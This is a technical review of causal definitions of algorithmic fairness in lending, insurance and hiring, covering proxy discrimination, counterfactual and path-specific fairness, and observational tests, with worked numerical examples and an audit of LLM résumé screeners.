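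Whether subtraction works also depends on the form of the equations. Suppose access to jobs multiplies people's earning power, so that X = A + P × U_X. Subtracting E[X|do(P)] then equalizes the average adjusted income across postcodes, but the variation due to U_X is still twice as large when P = 2 as when P = 1. A lender with a fixed cutoff would therefore refuse different shares of applicants from the two postcodes. The adjusted score meets only a weaker condition, which Kilbertus and colleagues call no proxy discrimination in expectation.

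They also define an individual version, which compares people who have the same covariates X but different values of the proxy P. The prediction depends only on P and X, so when X is fixed, any use of P changes the prediction. The individual version therefore effectively bans P as an input. The score X − P violates it, because two applicants who each earn $50,000 get different scores if their postcodes differ. A lender has to choose between treating equal incomes equally and removing the postcode's contribution to income.

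Kilbertus and colleagues justify the procedure mathematically and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that it requires a valid causal graph and a known form for the proxy's effect.

### Removing unresolved discrimination

The sceptical view leads to a similar calculation with a less convenient result. Let R be a resolving variable, say income, and let X now be savings, which depend on income and also on race, through inheritance:

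R = α_R A + U_R and X = α_X A + βR + U_X.

The lender again starts with a linear score, λ_R R + λ_X X. To set aside the influence of race that it accepts, it imagines drawing everyone's income at random from the overall distribution of incomes, which cuts the link between income and race. The score must then have the same distribution under do(A=0) and do(A=1). A now enters the score only through the term λ_X α_X A, so λ_X must be zero and the lender must discard savings. It therefore loses the information that savings carry about an applicant's thrift, U_X, even though thrift has nothing to do with race.

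If the score may take race as an input, the lender can keep savings by subtracting the part due to race:

Ŷ = λ_R R + λ_X(X − α_X A).

The lender could cancel a proxy's influence because the proxy was already an input. Here the unwanted influence comes from A itself, so the lender can offset it only by using A as an input. An American lender is barred from using race, so it would have to drop savings. Avoiding proxy discrimination is easier in this respect, because the finished score can be computed from income and postcode alone.

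### What lawyers mean by a proxy

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact, the American legal term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Such a practice is proxy discrimination when its usefulness to the firm comes at least partly from the disparate impact. The classic case is redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods as a covert way of excluding Black customers.

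In Prince and Schwarcz's main example of unintentional proxy discrimination, a life insurer uses a model that sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are strongly linked to certain cancers. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is a proxy for genetic risk but probably not for race, although Black applicants may well be harmed most. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added genetic data to the model, but it would predict them as well as before if the insurer added race instead.

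This definition differs from that of Kilbertus and colleagues, which does not involve the outcome. Suppose a home insurer labels postcode as a proxy for race but uses it only because some postcodes flood. Premiums change under an intervention on postcode, so this is proxy discrimination in the causal sense. It is not proxy discrimination in the legal sense, because postcode would predict flood damage just as well in a model that included race.

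Prince and Schwarcz also argue that firms will discriminate by proxy without knowing it. If a prohibited trait predicts the outcome and no permitted variable captures the same information more directly, a model trained for accuracy on enough data will reconstruct the trait. Banning the obvious proxies only shifts the model towards less obvious ones. This is a serious problem for methods that start from an analyst's list of proxies. Such methods work for a form with a name and a postcode, but nobody can label thousands of variables from a browsing history one at a time. In American lending, Regulation B does not cover these cases either, because a violation requires intent.

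*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines direct discrimination under European law. Direct discrimination needs no intent, and a firm can almost never justify it. It includes using a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a decision based on pregnancy was based on sex.

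To apply this to algorithms, Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity (how well someone could reconstruct A from P) from proxy use (how much P influences the predictions). A photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a system that processes it need not use that information. They propose that a claimant should show both capacity and use. They do not offer the test as a way to clear a model of discrimination, partly because the court has not applied the idea of an inextricable link consistently.

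Their analysis identifies two peculiarities of the causal definition. First, capacity is narrower, because a proxy must be a descendant of A. A feature that shares a common cause with A may reveal A very well and still not qualify. Second, use is broader, because the effect of intervening on a proxy includes its effects on other covariates. For instance, a hiring model might give great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's university subject. Since studying software engineering leads to more programming, changing the subject would change the prediction. An analyst who has labelled the subject as a proxy for gender would therefore find proxy discrimination, even though the model gives the subject almost no weight.

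### Statistical tests for proxies

Regulators and firms mostly look for correlations, which they can measure without a causal graph. On July 11, 2024, New York's financial regulator adopted Insurance Circular Letter 7, which covers insurers that use artificial intelligence or outside consumer data to decide which customers to accept and what to charge them (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*). Workforce Bulletin's *Insurers in the Crosshairs Part II* explains that insurers must assess how far such data correlate with membership of a protected class. New York thus identifies proxies by their capacity to predict that membership. If insurers find a correlation, they must consider whether a legitimate business need requires the data, so they may still be able to justify using a proxy.

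One way to measure capacity is to train a model to predict the protected attribute from all the other covariates together, as Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) do in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They score the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random member of the protected group above a random non-member. This catches combinations of features that reveal little separately. In experiments on seven datasets, they found that underrepresenting a disadvantaged group in the training data did less harm than researchers usually suppose, while proxies combined with labels biased against the group could be far more damaging. This fits the distinction between capacity and use, since inferring group membership helps a model predict biased labels.

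An average over the whole population can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes finding the range of a feature's values in which the group's share is highest, and flagging the feature if that share exceeds a threshold. Using the same threshold for every group would be inconsistent, because to reach 95%, a feature must multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by 614 for one that makes up 3%. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, fixes the multiplier instead. With a multiplier of 19, the threshold for the smaller group falls to about 37%.

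Sharma then uses the applicant's other covariates to adjust a flagged feature so that it reveals less about the group. In tests on synthetic data and a public dataset, this preserved more predictive accuracy than removing the feature. Setting the threshold also requires judgement. Sharma suggests using features that lenders have agreed to accept despite group differences, such as credit scores, as reference points.

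Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use a test closer to the legal idea of a variable standing in for a group. An auditor regresses an insurer's prices on the suspected proxy and some accepted risk factors, then adds race and repeats the regression. If the coefficient on the suspected proxy changes, it had been capturing part of the association between race and price. The usual formula for the standard error of this change treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. Huang and Hooker derive a formula that accounts for the overlap, which makes the standard error 92% smaller on average.

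They applied both formulas to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. The suspected proxy was the average cost of claims in each zip code, and the protected attribute was whether most residents were not white. The shift in the coefficient was not significant at any company under the usual formula, but it was significant at all 34 under the corrected one. At 16 of them, the coefficient moved by more than 10%, the threshold for flagging a company.

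The corrected statistics show that the shifts are real, but not that claim costs are a proxy for race. The coefficient will shift whenever claim costs are correlated with race and prices differ by race at the same claim cost. An insurer's territory ratings could produce that price difference, and an auditor who cannot see those ratings would then flag a harmless variable. Huang and Hooker concede that they controlled for only two factors and had quotes for only one type of driver. They present the results as an illustration of the method, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

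### A price that does not infer gender

If the harm lies in a feature's standing in for group membership, an insurer can remove it without listing any proxies. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, showed how, in work that *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in insurance. They begin with what happens when an insurer simply leaves A out. The expected claim given only the permitted covariates is an average of the group-specific expectations:

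E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A=a] × P(A=a | X).

The last factor is the probability of belonging to each group, given the covariates. A model that never sees A therefore still makes an implicit guess about it. The discrimination-free price replaces that guess with fixed weights, w(a), which are the same for every customer:

h(X) = Σₐ E[Y | X, A=a] × w(a).

The usual choice for w(a) is each group's share of all customers. In an invented health insurance portfolio of 589 customers, these fixed weights are 44.8% for women and 55.2% for men. The customers make 112 claims, women make more claims than men, and most of the smokers are women. The table gives claims per customer.

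| | Women | Men | Share who are women | Price with gender left out | Price with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 85% | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 30% | 0.176 | 0.184 |

With gender left out, smokers pay 0.053 more than non-smokers, mostly because a smoker is probably a woman. Fixed weights reduce this surcharge to 0.016, which reflects the difference between smokers and non-smokers of the same gender. They also reduce the share of total costs that women pay from 47.8% to 45.7%.

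Prices based on fixed weights may not cover the insurer's costs. Here they would cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by raising the weight on women to 48.3%. The formula also fails when some combination of covariates and group never occurs. If one covariate is attendance at a girls' college, the insurer has no data on men who attended from which to estimate the male expectation, so it has to drop the covariate or extrapolate.

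The insurer also needs to know customers' protected attributes to estimate the group-specific expectations, even though a customer's final price does not depend on their own attributes. But it may not need them for every customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that predicts claims for every group at once and fills in missing attributes as it learns. On synthetic data, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one when the records were complete, and much more accurate when many customers' attributes were missing.

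If A is the only common cause of X and Y and the weights are the population shares, the price h(x) is the average claim under do(X=x), so the smoking surcharge measures what smoking itself adds to claims. Lindholm and colleagues do not rely on this causal interpretation, and their definition of discrimination requires no causal graph.

The discrimination-free price can still depend indirectly on protected attributes, although *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes it as removing both their direct and indirect causal effects. If gender influences whether people smoke, it still influences what they pay. An analyst who labelled smoking as a proxy would find proxy discrimination in the causal sense, because intervening on smoking changes the price. Lindholm and colleagues say that their adjustment does not try to correct for historical or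 current injustice.

Averaging over race can even widen the gap between groups. In the red-car example, the expected accident rate given both covariates is X − A, and averaging over two equal groups gives a price of X − 0.5. Drivers with A = 1 would pay 1 more on average than the others, compared with 0.8 more when the insurer leaves race out, although the two groups have equally many accidents. Red cars are a weaker sign of aggressiveness when race is unknown, because some drivers choose them for other reasons. Holding race fixed strengthens the association between red cars and accidents, which raises the average price for the group that prefers red cars.

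## Do the two criteria allow the same covariates?

No. A predictor can be counterfactually fair and still exhibit proxy discrimination, or the reverse. The lender's model shows both cases, with the postcode's effect on income now set to 0.5:

P = A + U_P and X = A + 0.5P + U_X.

As before, P measures how easily people in the applicant's postcode can reach jobs, and X is income. Both are measured from a baseline, so they can be negative. An applicant with U_P = 0.2, U_X = −0.1 and A = 0 has P = 0.2 and X = 0. If A had been 1 for the same applicant, P would have been 1.2 and X 1.5.

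The score X − 0.5P equals A + U_X. Forcing P to a new value changes neither term, so there is no proxy discrimination. But the applicant scores −0.1 if A = 0 and 0.9 if A = 1, so the score is counterfactually unfair.

The score P − A equals U_P. The applicant scores 0.2 in either group, so this score is counterfactually fair. Under do(P=p), however, it becomes p − A, so changing p from 0 to 1 raises every score by 1.

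The two scores keep different information. X − 0.5P keeps the effect of race on pay that does not pass through the postcode. P − A keeps the part of the postcode that race does not explain, such as variation due to a taste for living near a station. Counterfactual fairness permits the use of that part because race did not cause it. An analyst who labels postcode as a proxy considers that part irrelevant, whatever its cause.

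A linear score can meet both criteria only if it is constant or a multiple of X − 0.5P − A, which equals U_X. Computing U_X requires race as an input. A lender barred from using race could still meet either criterion alone. X − 1.5P, which equals U_X − U_P, is counterfactually fair, and X − 0.5P meets the other criterion. To meet both, the lender would have to give everyone the same score.

### Why the criteria disagree

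One reason is that the two criteria change different variables. Changing A (race) also changes postcode and income. Changing P (postcode) does not change A or any effect of race on pay that bypasses the postcode.

Counterfactual fairness also compares each person with their own counterfactual, whereas the test for proxy discrimination compares whole populations. Suppose the proxy is a person's name, and there are two possible names. Half of employers prefer one name and half prefer the other, and people earn $50,000 if their employer prefers their name and $30,000 otherwise. If everyone were given the same name, half of them would earn $50,000, whichever name it was. A score based on income therefore exhibits no proxy discrimination, even though a different name would have changed every person's score. The individual version of the proxy discrimination test doesn't detect this effect either,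 because people with the same X can have different backgrounds, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out.

Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. *SPARC* (2024) presents counterfactual fairness as a total effect of zero across the population, the weaker condition that Kusner and colleagues rejected.

The remaining difference is that both criteria allow effects to cancel, while the path-based definitions of Kilbertus and colleagues do not. The fair red-car predictor, X − A, has a direct arrow from A and a path from A through X, so it is not allowed under the sceptical view with no resolving variables. The insurer could then use neither race nor car colour and would have to charge everyone the same. In the earlier numerical example, the mean squared error of its predictions would rise from 0 to 1.

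One argument for a strict rule is that cancellation requires the right coefficients. If race shifts the taste for red cars by 1 and the insurer estimates 0.8, the predictor X − 0.8A still changes by 0.2 with race. Statisticians often assume that effects along different paths do not cancel exactly, since in nature that would be a coincidence. Kilbertus and colleagues note that this assumption, called faithfulness, fails when someone designs a predictor to make the effects cancel.

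The table breaks down the effect of changing A from 0 to 1 in the lender's model. The effect along each path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

| Score | A→Ŷ | A→P→Ŷ | A→P→X→Ŷ | A→X→Ŷ | All paths | Paths through P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| X − 0.5P | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P − A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X − 1.5P | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
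| X − 0.5P − A | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, a score is counterfactually fair if the effects along all paths sum to zero, and free of proxy discrimination if the effects along paths through P sum to zero. All five scores fail the strict rule.

### Marking each path as fair or unfair

Path-specific fairness generalizes these sums. The analyst marks every path from A to Ŷ as fair or unfair and requires that the prediction stay the same when A changes only along the unfair paths. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe how to calculate the effect of this change by going through the variables in causal order, passing on the new value of A along the unfair paths and its actual value along the others.

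Suppose only the paths through the postcode are unfair, and the lender uses the score X − 0.5P. For the applicant above, who has A = 0, changing A along those paths raises P to 1.2. Income then depends on the new postcode but the original race, so X = 0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, the same as before.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, explain such a partial change by analogy with a nicotine patch, which delivers nicotine without smoke. They define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along disallowed paths, and cite a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court in support. The court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". They take this to mean changing the protected attribute while holding the applicant's job characteristics fixed.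 Counterfactual fairness would also change any of those characteristics that race had influenced.

Which paths are unfair depends on the case. Nabi and Shpitser would let gender affect hiring through a fitness test for a construction job, but not for an accounting job.

Marking every path as unfair gives counterfactual fairness. Marking every path except those through a resolving variable expresses the sceptical view, and marking only paths through a proxy expresses the benevolent view. This last choice does not exactly match proxy discrimination, because changing A moves people between only some postcodes, while do(P=p) can set any postcode.

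*PC-Fairness* (2019) adds a choice of which observations to condition on. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) sorts earlier criteria by which paths they count and which observations they condition on. For example, counterfactual fairness and "total causal fairness" both count every path, but only counterfactual fairness conditions on a person's A and X.

The marks also determine which effects may offset each other. Effects along unfair paths can cancel each other, but an effect along a fair path cannot offset one along an unfair path. The score P − A passes if the direct arrow and the postcode paths are all marked unfair, since −1 and 1 sum to zero, but it fails if only the postcode paths are.

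Kusner and colleagues gave their own version in the supplement to their paper. It keeps a covariate at its actual value if the covariate lies on no unfair path. In the Berkeley case, that could mean holding the choice of course fixed. But the definition cannot separate the fair and unfair parts of a covariate that lies on both kinds of path. Suppose race affects income directly, which the analyst accepts, and also through postcode, which the analyst does not. Income and postcode then both lie on an unfair path, so the definition holds neither fixed and reduces to counterfactual fairness.

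### Removing only the unfair influence

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model of the data while constraining the unfair effect to a narrow range. They used records from Broward County, Florida, to predict which defendants would reoffend, treating the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path as unfair. Without the constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out reduced it to 64.0%.

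In some cases their method must average over covariates on the unfair paths, so it ignores an individual's actual values. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects those values instead. Suppose the lender marks the direct arrow and the postcode paths as unfair, and an applicant has A = 1, P = 1.2 and X = 1.5. The correction works as follows.

1. Infer the background variables from the equations: U_P = 0.2 and U_X = −0.1.
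2. Recalculate the postcode as if A were 0, which gives P = 0.2.
3. Recalculate income from the corrected postcode and the applicant's actual race: X = 1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.
4. Predict from the corrected values, using A = 0 wherever the outcome depends directly on race.

The result retains U_P, which the score X − 0.5P discards. Chiappa and Gillam criticize the constraint of Kilbertus and colleagues for removing the whole proxy rather than only the part that came from A. The criticism is sound if the only thing wrong with a postcode is that race influenced it, but a name that has no bearing on repayment contains nothing worth keeping.

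They tested the method on census data, predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 while removing the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Accuracy fell from about 83% to about 80%. They report 72% accuracy for Nabi and Shpitser's method, compared with 82% without its constraint. But with longer training, their own method's accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a trivial classifier, so the advantage depended on when they stopped training.

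They also used the real Berkeley records of 4,526 applicants, in which 45.5% of men and 30.4% of women were admitted. After adding artificial direct discrimination against women, they predicted admissions with 71.6% accuracy from sex and department, and with 67.9% accuracy from department alone in a way that ignored the discrimination. Their corrected predictor reached 67.1%, so it lost little of the legitimate information.

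### What an analyst must assume to estimate a path effect

A path effect involves a combination that nobody ever experiences, such as the income a person would have with one race and the postcode they would have had with another. Consider the simplest case, with one covariate X between A and the outcome, and let W be the recorded covariates that A does not affect. Nabi and Shpitser then give the average direct effect of changing A from a′ to a as

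Σ (E[Y | a, x, w] − E[Y | a′, x, w]) × P(x | a′, w) × P(w),

where the sum runs over all values x and w. The formula compares the two groups at the same X, then weights each comparison by how common that X is in group a′.

It is valid only if, among people with the same W, no unrecorded factor influences any two of A, X and Y. It also requires a less familiar assumption, that among those people, the outcome someone would have in one group at a given X is unrelated to the X they would have had in the other group. No experiment can check this directly, because no one can be in both groups.

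If a hidden common cause makes an effect impossible to calculate, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that cause or finding a substitute for it. Otherwise, the analyst can constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be calculated. This works only if the combined effect is at least as large as the unfair one, for instance because all the paths act in the same direction. In the score P − A, the direct effect is −1 and the effect through the postcode is 1, so the sum is zero and an analyst who looked only at the sum would miss both effects. The last resort is to calculate bounds on the effect. Nabi and Shpitser described this as an open problem in general, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes a later method for calculating them.

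Chiappa and Gillam's correction also depends on the form of the equations. If race affects income in a way the model leaves out, the missing effect ends up in the estimated U_X and affects any predictor that uses U_X. They therefore penalize the model during training if the inferred background variables differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues had objected to a similar penalty in earlier work, arguing that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness and that the causal mechanism needs its own justification. If A and the background variables are independent, a difference between groups shows that the model is wrong, but the model can also be wrong when there is no difference.

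### An audit of résumé screeners

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) measures path effects in language models that score résumés. Auditors often insert or alter demographic details such as names, which breaks the normal relationships between gender or race and the rest of the résumé. *PopResume* instead uses 60,884 profiles drawn from American population statistics. Gender, race, age, state and education came from a census survey, years of experience from a household survey, and names from official name records. Fixed rules turned each profile into a résumé for one of five occupations: nursing, teaching, software development, accounting or construction.

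Four models received the résumés as text, and four received them as images, with and without a photograph. Each model scored every résumé's suitability for the job from 0 to 100. To avoid specifying every causal link between variables, Yu and colleagues used Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model, which sorts variables into broad groups. They then split the average effect of gender or race into effects through qualifications (education and experience), effects through proxies (name and state) and a remaining direct effect. Since qualifications and proxies may influence each other, they calculated the effects with each group changed first and averaged the results.

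The two results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, in points. A positive number means the model favoured men in the first row and white applicants in the second.

| Comparison | Direct | Through proxies | Through qualifications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, men and women | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 | −0.03 |
| Accountants, white and non-white | +0.02 | −1.12 | +1.22 | +0.12 |

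Neither total differs significantly from zero, so an audit of overall effects would have found no significant difference. Among software developers, men scored higher because of their qualifications, but the other two effects offset this advantage. An auditor who accepts differences due to qualifications would still object to those two effects.

Yu and colleagues found a near-zero total effect with opposing direct and indirect effects in 6 of their 120 tests. This count understates cancellation because it leaves out cases like the accountants, where effects through proxies offset effects through qualifications and the direct effect is close to zero. Effects through both proxies and qualifications were significant in 53 tests.

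The direct effects are harder to interpret. They were significant in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé did not state the protected attribute or include a photograph. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names and used it. But an inference from a name is an effect through a proxy, and the résumés contained no separate channel for gender or race. The direct effects probably result from how Yu and colleagues grouped the data for estimation. They sorted first names into broad categories such as male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and states into four regions, so the method would count a model's response to differences between names within a category as direct. Photographs provide a separate channel, and adding them noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

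Yu and colleagues did not check whether their method recovers a bias of known size, and they acknowledge that others might classify the covariates differently. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures may not describe current screeners.

### Which inputs each criterion allows

The table applies each criterion to one input at a time. "Must cancel" means the input is acceptable only if the predictor offsets the relevant effects. The row for unresolved discrimination applies the path definition strictly, so it excludes the earlier method of keeping savings as an input and subtracting the part due to race.

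| Criterion | A | Proxy | Resolving variable | Another descendant of A | Non-descendant of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | A's effects must cancel | A's effects must cancel | A's effects must cancel | A's effects must cancel | Allowed |
| No proxy discrimination | Allowed | The proxy's effects must cancel | Allowed, but any effects of the proxy must cancel | Allowed, but any effects of the proxy must cancel | Allowed |
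| No unresolved discrimination | Not allowed | Allowed only if A reaches it solely through resolving variables | Allowed | Allowed only if A reaches it solely through resolving variables | Allowed |
| Path-specific fairness | Allowed if the direct path is fair; otherwise unfair effects must cancel | Allowed along fair paths; unfair effects must cancel | Allowed if the analyst marks its paths as fair | Allowed along fair paths; unfair effects must cancel | Allowed |

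## Can either criterion be tested with ordinary data?

A lender's records hold A, X and Y for each past applicant, and the lender can add the predictions Ŷ. A test is observational if it uses only the joint distribution of these four variables. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are all observational. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational test can in general establish whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even after the analyst has decided which variables are resolving.

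### Two graphs with the same records

The proof compares two models that generate identical data. In both, A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, Y is 1 for a borrower who repays and −1 for one who defaults, and the covariates are X₁ and X₂. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | A→X₁, X₁→Y, A→X₂, X₁→X₂ | A→Y, Y→X₂, A→X₁, X₂→X₁ |
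| Repayment | Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁) | Y = 1 with probability σ(2A) |
| X₁ | Normal with variance 1, centred on A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and otherwise on A − 1 | A + X₂ |
| X₂ | X₁ − A | Normal with variance 1, centred on Y |

For an applicant with A = 1, X₁ = 0.5 and X₂ = −0.5, the probability of repayment in Graph 1 is σ(1), or 73%. In Graph 2, belonging to group 1 makes the odds of repayment e² to 1, and the low value of X₂ multiplies them by e^(−1). The odds are then e to 1, which is again a probability of 73%. The two models give the same probability for every applicant.

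The best score is X₁ in Graph 1 and A + X₂ in Graph 2, and the two are always equal. Suppose the lender labels X₁ as resolving. In Graph 1, race affects the score only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In Graph 2, the score takes A and X₂ as inputs, so race affects it both directly and through Y and X₂. This is unresolved discrimination, but the lender cannot detect it from the records.

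Whether Graph 2 satisfies the path definition depends on which inputs the analyst draws. A lender who computed the same score from X₁ would make identical predictions and satisfy the definition.

The theorem also covers the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds, which is X₂ in both graphs. If Y is the resolving variable, X₂ is acceptable in Graph 2, where race affects it only through Y, but not in Graph 1, where race affects it directly.

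The example works because it violates faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Graph 1 implies that Y is independent of A given X₁. Graph 2 has an arrow from A to Y and does not imply this independence, but its coefficients happen to balance so that the independence holds anyway. Similarly, Graph 2 implies that X₂ is independent of A given Y, which holds in Graph 1 only by coincidence. An analyst who assumes faithfulness can rule out some graphs and sometimes determine from data whether there is unresolved discrimination.

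### Estimating proxy discrimination

The definition of proxy discrimination compares Ŷ under do(P=p) and do(P=p′), and Kilbertus and colleagues note that observational methods can't in general determine these distributions either. The situation improves once the analyst accepts a graph. If A is the only common cause of the proxy and the covariates, then

P(Ŷ | do(P=p)) = Σₐ P(Ŷ | P=p, A=a) × P(A=a),

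and every term on the right is available from records that include race. Suppose a lender approves 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 in a badly connected postcode, and 60% and 80% in a well-connected one. The groups are of equal size overall, but group 0 makes up 80% of the first postcode and 20% of the second. A direct comparison of the postcodes gives approval rates of 44% and 76%. Weighting the groups equally gives 50% and 70%, so moving everyone from one postcode to the other would raise approvals by 20 percentage points, not 32.

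Like the discrimination-free insurance price, this calculation fails if one group has no members in a postcode.

An experiment could also show whether a predictor discriminates by proxy, at least when a researcher can change the proxy, such as the name on a form. Counterfactual fairness is harder to test because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

### What a fair predictor looks like in the data

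Even so, counterfactual fairness has consequences that can be observed in ordinary data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derived these consequences in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, partly to keep predictors accurate when the population changes. They require that a prediction stay the same when an attribute that should not matter changes. If that attribute is protected, this requirement is counterfactual fairness.

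Let W be the part of the covariates that A does not affect. Veitch and colleagues show that a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair exactly when it depends on W alone, at least if A is discrete. If Ŷ is counterfactually fair, any independence between W and A must therefore also hold between Ŷ and A.

The analyst can read these independences off the graph. Two variables may be associated if a path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable in the path, which means comparing only people who share the same value of it, normally blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable that the arrows on both sides point into. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst conditions on it. Everyone in the records was selected, so using the records means conditioning on selection.

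The result also depends on whether the covariates affect the outcome, as risk factors affect disease (causal prediction), or the outcome affects the covariates, as disease affects an X-ray image (anti-causal prediction).

| How the data arose | Path between W and A | What a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, with a common cause of Y and A or selection on them | W ← Y ← common cause → A, or W ← Y → selection ← A | Equalized odds |
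| Causal, with a common cause but no selection | W → Y ← common cause → A | Demographic parity |
| Causal, with selection but no common cause, and a purely spurious association | W → Y → selection ← A | Equalized odds |

In the anti-causal case, the path between W and A runs through Y, so conditioning on Y blocks it. In the causal case with a common cause, Y is a collider, so W and A are independent unless we condition on Y. An auditor who checked equalized odds in this case could find a violation in a fair predictor.

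Causal data with selection need the extra condition in the last row. An association between A and Y is purely spurious if, given A, only W carries information about Y. Suppose instead that race also affects income, which affects default. Conditioning on Y blocks the path through selection but opens another, A → income → Y ← W, where Y is a collider, so equalized odds no longer follows.

All three results assume that A and W have no common cause. The family's region in the earlier lending example breaks this assumption, because region affects group membership and is itself a covariate that group membership does not affect. A lender that flags everyone from the poor region flags 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, yet the rule is counterfactually fair. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) covers such cases by showing that a counterfactually fair predictor is independent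 of A given any valid adjustment set. Such a set blocks every path between A and Ŷ except those on which all the arrows run from A to Ŷ. It also contains no variable that A's influence on Ŷ passes through or affects. Region is a valid adjustment set here, and within each region the lender flags either everyone or no one, whatever their group.

### Why passing the test proves little

A predictor that lacks the required independence is not counterfactually fair if the graph is correct, but Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why one that has it may still be unfair. First, the independences describe distributions, while the criterion concerns individuals. A predictor whose overall distribution stayed the same under do(A=a) and do(A=a′) would show the same independences even if individual people's predictions changed. Second, Ŷ can be independent of A in the data even though A affects it,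 for example if the graph omits a common cause of A and X, or if some values of A never occur in the data.

Fawkes and Evans show how wide the gap is with the smallest possible example, in which A affects a yes-or-no prediction. There are four kinds of people: those who would be approved in either group, those who would be refused in either group, those who would be approved only in group 1, and those who would be approved only in group 0. Suppose that, in the records, the lender approves half of each group.

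| Share of people who would be | Fair case | Intermediate case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in either group | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Refused in either group | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Approved only in group 1 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Approved only in group 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |

All three columns produce the same records and satisfy demographic parity. In the worst case, every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

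Fawkes and Evans prove that in general no set of independences bounds the share of people whose prediction would stay the same. Approval rates can bound it. If the lender refuses only 10% of each group, group membership can change the decision for at most 20% of people. But this bound holds only because refusals are rare, and everyone who was refused might still have been approved had they belonged to the other group.

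They also show that a randomly chosen model with discrete variables that satisfies the independences has zero probability of being fair. For almost every discrete model, the only counterfactually fair predictors are functions of non-descendants of A. In such a model, if A affects every covariate, a fair predictor must give everyone the same score, much like the lottery that Nilforoshan and colleagues derived for college admissions. A uniform shift, as in the red-car example, is again the exception.

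### When a group measure is equivalent to counterfactual fairness

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds assumptions strong enough to make the test work in both directions. It covers three ways a dataset can acquire an association between A and Y. In each, A also affects some covariates that give no further information about Y.

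- **Measurement error:** W → true outcome → recorded outcome Y ← A. For example, race does not affect whether a person reoffends, but it affects whether the police record the offence.
- **Selection on the label:** W → Y → selection ← A. People with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are richer people, and the dataset contains only those tested.
- **Selection on predictors:** Y ← W → selection ← A. A bank has repayment data only on its own customers, and both their finances and their group affect whether they chose that bank.

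Anthis and Veitch conclude that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity under measurement error, to equalized odds under selection on the label, and to calibration under selection on predictors.

Under measurement error, the only path between W and A passes through Y, which is a collider, so W and A are independent. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only W and therefore satisfies demographic parity. Conversely, if a predictor also uses a covariate that A affects, an open path runs from A through that covariate to Ŷ. Under faithfulness every open path produces an association, so Ŷ depends on A and demographic parity fails. A predictor that satisfies parity must therefore use only W. The other two measures don't work here, because conditioning on Y opens the path between W and A, and the arrow from A to Y means the groups have different recorded outcomes even at the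 same W.

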